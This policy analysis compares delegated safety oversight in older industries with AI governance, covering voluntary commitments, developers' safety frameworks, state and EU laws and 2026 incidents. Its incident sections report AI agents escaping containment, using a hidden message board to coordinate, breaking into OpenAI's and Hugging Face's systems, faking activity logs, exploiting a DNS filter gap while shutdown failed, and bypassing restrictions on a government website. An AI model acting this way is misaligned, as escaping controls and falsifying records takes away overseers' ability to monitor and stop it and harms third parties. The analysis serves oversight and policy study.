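Accident inquiries study failures, so they can make a regulatory arrangement look worse than it is. The FAA also delegated most of the certification work on aircraft that never crashed. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The amount of delegation therefore cannot by itself explain why the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous when most other airliners were not.

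Commercial flying in the United States became very safe under this system. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over about two decades. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, while the country had between 10.5 and 11 million commercial flights a year. These figures are evidence against the view that delegating checks to a manufacturer must end in disaster.

The American airline safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. It excludes the 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Most of the credit may also belong to pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and the investigators who study every accident and many near misses. The January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people and ended the long run without a major crash, but it had little to do with how the FAA certifies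 airliners.

The current delegation programme, which dates from 2005, gave manufacturers more say over who represents the FAA. The transport department's inspector general warned in 2011 that the programme had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving these representatives, and that some FAA offices did not deal effectively with poor performers. The House committee added that the good safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. So the decades of safe flying partly reflect an older arrangement, in which the FAA supervised its representatives more closely.

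### Who could stop the work

In all four industries, the companies did most of the safety work themselves. Oversight arrangements differed in what outsiders learned about that work and in whether those outsiders could and would stop a dangerous operation.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, with the NRC and an insurer | Grade the plant, raise its premium, shut it down | All of them missed the damage at Davis-Besse for years |
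| British offshore safety case | Refuse to let the platform run | A weak argument can pass if nobody challenges it |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Very little | Nobody checked the companies' own reports |
| Japanese nuclear regulation before 2011 | Order improvements | The regulator deferred to the industry |
| FAA delegation to Boeing | Refuse or withdraw the certificate | Officials did not know how MCAS had changed |

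INPO and the safety case come closest to keeping the operator responsible while giving outsiders real power. INPO's visitors know how a plant works because many of them run one, and the NRC can close a plant without their agreement. Both arrangements fit the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that prime responsibility stays with the operator. The Japanese regulator and the FAA also had strong formal powers, but they lacked the will or the information to use them in time.

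These arrangements amount to partial delegation. A utility could rely on INPO to compare its plant with the best ones, which would have been hard to do alone. But the utility still had to look for faults between visits, because a team that comes every two years will miss most of what happens. Boeing's managers could let the FAA decide how safe an airliner had to be, but the FAA could not properly make that decision about MCAS without the knowledge of Boeing's pilots and engineers.

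### How far the comparison with AI goes

These examples are an imperfect guide for anyone who wants an aviation-style regulator for AI. Investigators of platforms, reactors and airliners knew roughly what an accident would look like, and engineers had studied burning gas and overheated fuel for decades. Occidental could have listed a gas leak in a safety case for Piper Alpha long before anyone removed the valve. An AI developer has no complete list of the ways a new model could do serious harm, so even a well-argued safety case might address the wrong ones. Engineers can also calculate when a steel pipe will burst, but nobody can yet predict everything a large AI model will do.

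AI also changes faster than offshore oil. Piper Alpha burned in July 1988, Cullen reported in November 1990, and the safety case rules took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in five years, so slow regulators are a bigger problem for AI than for oil. Slow repairs may be a smaller problem, because a developer can often change a safeguard in an afternoon, while no platform operator could change a fire wall that quickly.

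When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a manager could show a visitor from another plant how everything worked. AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods, so visits by teams from rival companies would be much harder to arrange. Like the utilities, though, AI developers have a reason to cooperate, because a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them.

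Regulators were also able to ground every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, because each one had a known owner. A developer can withdraw a model even faster if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies.

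## What AI developers have done under voluntary promises

American officials have long had the power to close a nuclear plant or ground an airliner. They had no comparable power over frontier models when these became popular in 2023, so governments asked the developers for promises instead.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), guard the weights of unreleased models, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

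At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to its promises and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

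Neither set of promises carried penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2023 promises with what the 16 signers had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let only the staff who needed its model weights access them. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

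The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The second weakest was rewards for outsiders who report faults, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had clear arrangements for sharing private information with the government.

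All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. None kept the promise to support initiatives that help citizens understand the technology. This fits Trout's argument that competition rewards only the safety work that customers notice.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose how scored zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but eight of them got those marks because they had no models that generated either. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed.

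The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes a broader index in which outside experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control much more capable systems.

### How safety frameworks treat rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A developer that writes its own safety framework also has to decide what to do if its rivals are less careful.

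OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. The stated reason is that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

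The clause relies on a more careful version of the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway. It might let OpenAI drop a safeguard against a danger that a rival's model already creates, but not one against a danger that only its own model poses.

But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than a careless rival. If its safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped only 50%, for example, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether that condition holds. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without the group. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision on a release, though the board can reverse it.

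In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead over its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company has since argued that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

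Kaplan's reason is serious when a rival is close behind. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners then, as in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, and the new promise no longer applies in that situation. The old promise did apply, but Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone's permission.

Neither company says obeying the law is enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

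### The July break-in and the first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that separate AI agents had used an internal software service as a message board and reached the internet through it.

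On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that its standards "must stay ahead of those risks".

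OpenAI reported that this restraint caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. An outside body might have ordered a pause after the break-in, since Hugging Face could report the attack. But the evidence about Astra came from tests of an unreleased model on OpenAI's own computers, so only OpenAI could act on it at once.

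Before July, however, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored some training and testing in which models used tools. A developer may be the only party able to detect a danger, but it still has to fund the monitoring needed to do so.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about Critical models. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached that level. It let some of Astra's training continue under its strictest controls, while much of the other work stayed paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

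The rule required only that OpenAI specify good enough safeguards. OpenAI could say it had done so, but it also decided what counted as good enough. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but in mid-August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, it was still rewriting the framework.

### The September pause

The stronger controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training was working on a research question. It was supposed to be able to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a chatbot outside the company.

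OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member responded three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

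OpenAI's safety case for this work had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The incident disproved that assumption. OpenAI ended the training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The model that had escaped did not go back into training, and OpenAI planned to start a new run.

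On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI stopped its best models in September because one of them had asked a chatbot some questions. The lost time probably cost OpenAI far more than any lawsuit over those questions could have, so a company that cared only about damages would hardly have stopped them. The pause is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up money to deal with a danger before it does serious harm.

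The pause is weaker evidence of goodwill, because OpenAI was under pressure. The Senate was investigating the July break-in, newspapers were reporting new incidents almost daily, and technology executives were due at the White House the day after the Astra announcement. King's research on other industries suggests that firms regulate themselves better when they fear government regulation. We can't tell from the pause whether OpenAI acted from conscience, fear or both.

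### An accord without penalties

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, on 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and release frontier models:

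1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

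The accord created no new legal requirements, but it says that turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He also expected the companies to monitor one another. He told reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

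The accord was the government's second voluntary scheme of the year. In June, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

American nuclear operators also monitor one another, but an insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission back up that monitoring. Under the accord, a company's internal teams and outside auditor report to its board, and nobody outside the company gains the power to stop anything. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

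The four layers could still do some good. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff may learn things that a chief executive would rather not pass on, and employees can quote a public promise when a manager wants to skip a test. NPR noted that the companies were already doing or had already promised some of this. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing".

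The signers and officials disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks's phrase is accurate in that the government could have supervised the developers but asked them to supervise themselves, which is nearly the opposite of full delegation.

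### Safety cases that the developer approves

OpenAI wrote on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it hoped that these documents would eventually become full safety cases like those in other dangerous industries. It called this goal an "aspirational north star" because each new generation of AI may behave less predictably than a reactor or an aircraft.

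OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the system the company had built by then. According to 日本時事新聞, researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then staff use it for ordinary work, and finally the public gets access. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

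OpenAI's precautions differ by stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer offers much protection. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour before staff use it, and monitors everything it does for signs that it is sending confidential data elsewhere.

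Some of the changes address the September failure directly. A central system called the Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers forgot to build a stop function into their own programs. If the Control Room breaks down, the frontier models that depend on it also stop.

No outsider knew OpenAI's network well enough to design all this, but an outsider could have questioned the design. A sceptical engineer with the HSE's power to reject a safety case might have asked OpenAI in August what would happen if a model reached the internet and the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both groups may be strict, but they belong to the organisation that loses money when a model is late.

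### Anthropic's delay and the limits of goodwill

Anthropic recently delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Amodei confirmed the delays in November, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. They add that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether.

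The delay came months after Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause, so the wording of a safety framework does not reliably predict what a company will do. A company can delay a model without having promised to, or withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one careful company can make others more careful, an effect it calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says many recruits join the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he admits that leading the field also speeds it up.

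This mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits can see and compare. It did little for the security of model weights, which was the worst area in the study by Wang and her colleagues, with most companies publishing nothing about it. It also depends on managers listening to the people they hire. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns, months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

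Developers have also been slow to tell outsiders about their mistakes. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that hosts Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Even the most limited form of partial delegation would require a developer to tell the authorities what it knows, and three months is a long delay when another agent could do the same thing the next day.

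A developer can also be too confident in its own safeguards. In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of September it had reported four cases of its models reaching the internet during tests and entering other organisations' systems without permission.

Even if most developers are careful, the public's safety also depends on the others. Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 59%. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor Anthropic's delay obliged any other company to wait. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

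## What AI laws require and what outside checkers can see

Three American states and the European Union now have laws that bind frontier developers regardless of any voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It inspired New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

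### What California leaves to the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside testers.

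Legislators defined a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm has to come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

But SB 53 sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. One developer could tolerate a 1% chance of a thousand deaths and another only a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply. Elected representatives may be the right people to decide how much danger strangers must accept, but California's have so far left the most important part of that decision to the companies.

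A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore didn't prevent Anthropic, in February 2026, from narrowing its promise to pause. OpenAI's clause about matching less careful rivals is also compatible with the law, because the clause is part of the framework OpenAI has to follow.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that legislators may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and to disclose their evidence. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws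 later.

The state has few tools for checking, however. Cal OES, California's emergency services agency, must review the incident reports it receives. It also gets summaries of how developers assess the risks of using their models internally, every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives the agency no right to test a model, inspect a company or stop a release. Singer and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

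California's legislators did not think obeying SB 53 would be enough to ensure safety. They wrote into it that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law's duties also add to those under other laws, so a developer that has followed its own safety framework can still face a negligence claim. Here the law treats AI developers much more like the maker of Phenergan than like the maker of the catheter.

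### How the four laws divide the work

The other three laws also rely on the developer to find and measure the danger, but differ over outside checks and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the risk? | Developer, within categories set by law | Developer, within categories set by law | Developer, within categories set by law | Developer; the code names four risks it must consider |
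| Who sets the acceptable level? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Who tests? | Developer | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office may also test |
| Who is told of an incident, and when? | Cal OES, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code |
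| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's first version was stricter, with penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Unlike California, New York created a new office with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The office could therefore respond to a newly discovered danger without waiting for the legislature. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office will also enforce some of the law, alongside the state's attorney general.

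Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and its requirement to hire an auditor takes effect a year after its other provisions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The reporting deadline in the table comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which summarised the version of the bill that legislators passed.

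The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drew up a code of practice in 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

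The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer sets the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

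The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. These rules are much closer to the British safety case than SB 53 is, because an official can question the developer's argument. But European developers, unlike oil platform operators, don't have to wait for approval and may put a model on the market while the Office is still reviewing it.

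A developer with $40 billion in yearly sales could owe the EU up to $1.2 billion in fines, but no more than $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. Suppose its framework requires a test that would delay a launch by a week and cost $20 million in sales. Under SB 53, skipping the test would save the company $19 million even if the state were certain to find out and impose the full $1 million fine.

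That calculation leaves out the embarrassment of a public lawsuit and the customers it might drive away. If someone is later hurt, the violation can also help them prove negligence. These losses could easily exceed the fine, but they depend on someone discovering the violation.

### Federal law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In mid-September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating one that would have gone well beyond the state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so a weak federal law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

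Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled by the end of the month. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

Two senators tried to pass narrower bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried first with his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Trump and the heads of six companies signed their voluntary accord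 the same day.

A developer can't treat the failure of Warner's bill as a public decision that existing precautions are adequate. Friedman's reply to people who cannot wait for the political process would support the argument that Congress has considered regulating AI and decided against it, and that voters' representatives are therefore content with the present risks. But the Senate did not vote on the substance of the bill, and one senator's objection doesn't show what the majority wants.

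### The order against Anthropic

The federal government can still act quickly without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order.

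Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The department gave no details of its security concern at first. It later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), which contains a letter from five Democratic senators. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

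The order shows that governments can sometimes act fast enough to stop a frontier model. It took effect faster than American regulators grounded the 737 MAX. But officials used export control laws, which normally cover transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use unprecedented and noted doubts about whether the government may decide who can use an AI system.

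The five senators supported action against real security risks but objected that nobody outside the administration knew the standard. They asked which officials make such decisions, how a company can present technical evidence or appeal, and how the administration distinguishes a jailbreak that engineers can fix from an unacceptable danger. They also feared that businesses would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice.

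When the government's power to intervene is unpredictable, a developer that wants to delegate safety decisions also can't know in advance what risk is acceptable. Anthropic could not have read a rule in May and learned what level of jailbreak risk the government would accept. If officials take no action against the next model, they may have examined it and found it safe enough, or they may not have noticed a problem, so a developer should not treat their silence as approval.

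### Enforcement in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

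The argument was about what OpenAI had meant by a sentence in its framework, and a developer that had promised less would have been harder to accuse. Any law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to write vague ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring frameworks to state specific tests and thresholds, which Singer and colleagues say is one of the choices California still has to make.

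The break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test, yet an official from Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack.

The official's answer follows from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The incident could otherwise have qualified only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls or monitoring. That clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

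Later that month METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the break-in. About 1,200 agents had found the hidden message board, roughly 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for evaluations did not cover the faked logs. Whether the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. The state gave its answer before METR and Redwood published their findings.

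Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for AI, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the break-in. He is the only person who can sue for penalties under SB 53.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and a spokesperson replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Cal OES has said that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But an attack by escaped AI agents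 on another company was not trivial, and reports of near misses are most useful to a regulator before anyone has been hurt.

The EU's code might have covered the incident, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Lawyers could still dispute how far that duty extends to models in testing that European customers can't buy.

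### The people who do the checking

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they also work on innovation, international policy and other parts of the AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and has tested many frontier models before release. It tests them by agreement with developers and has no power to block a model.

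The American state bodies are newer to the subject. Cal OES mostly prepares for earthquakes, wildfires and other emergencies, and New York's office within the Department of Financial Services did not have a name when Davis Polk described it. Neither needs to match a developer's whole research department, since a few good engineers can ask hard questions about a safety report, but they must be able to recognise an answer that makes no sense.

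The careers of the people behind *Trust but Verify* suggest how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, another went to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group went to OpenAI. Such moves can help a regulator if they bring in people who know how developers work, but they can also make officials reluctant to offend a future employer. A state agency will also struggle to match a frontier developer's pay.

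### Models that nobody outside can use

Outsiders can at least try a public model, but not one that only the developer's staff use, such as the models involved in OpenAI's incidents in July and September.

SB 53 is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their models. A developer's framework must address this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers can submit summaries of their assessments confidentially through Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank, but it also prevents outside scientists from spotting errors in a summary that the developer writes from assessments it designed and carried out.

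Employees are another source of information. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation. That law helps less when the danger is lawful, as the missing warning about MCAS partly was.

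### Auditors the developer chooses

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers. The developer hires the auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Industrial plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the trial there, with poor results.

Illinois auditors will also have a narrow job. They will confirm whether a company has complied with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If a framework promises a test for biological weapons before each release, the auditor can check that the test took place. The audit may not cover whether the test was good or whether the company should have looked for a different danger. A company with a demanding framework could therefore fail its audit while a company with a weak one passes.

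The audit is still worth having. Boeing's staff kept a worrying simulator result from the FAA, and an auditor who compares a developer's records with its public claims might find a similar omission. Publicly failing the audit would also be awkward for a company whose customers care about safety.

However, there may not be enough good auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not require audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring other expertise, but warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even in a well-built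 test, a model's behaviour may not predict its behaviour in use.

No law required OpenAI to let the METR and Redwood investigators in. They worked out in detail how the agents had cooperated, which the public would probably not have learned otherwise. But OpenAI let them examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

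The researchers could therefore explain the models' behaviour far better than the managers'. The inquiries into Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX were valuable largely because they examined both the technology and the managers' behaviour. Those investigators could demand documents and question witnesses, while researchers invited in by a developer may not be invited back if they ask too many questions.

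### Evaluators inside the company

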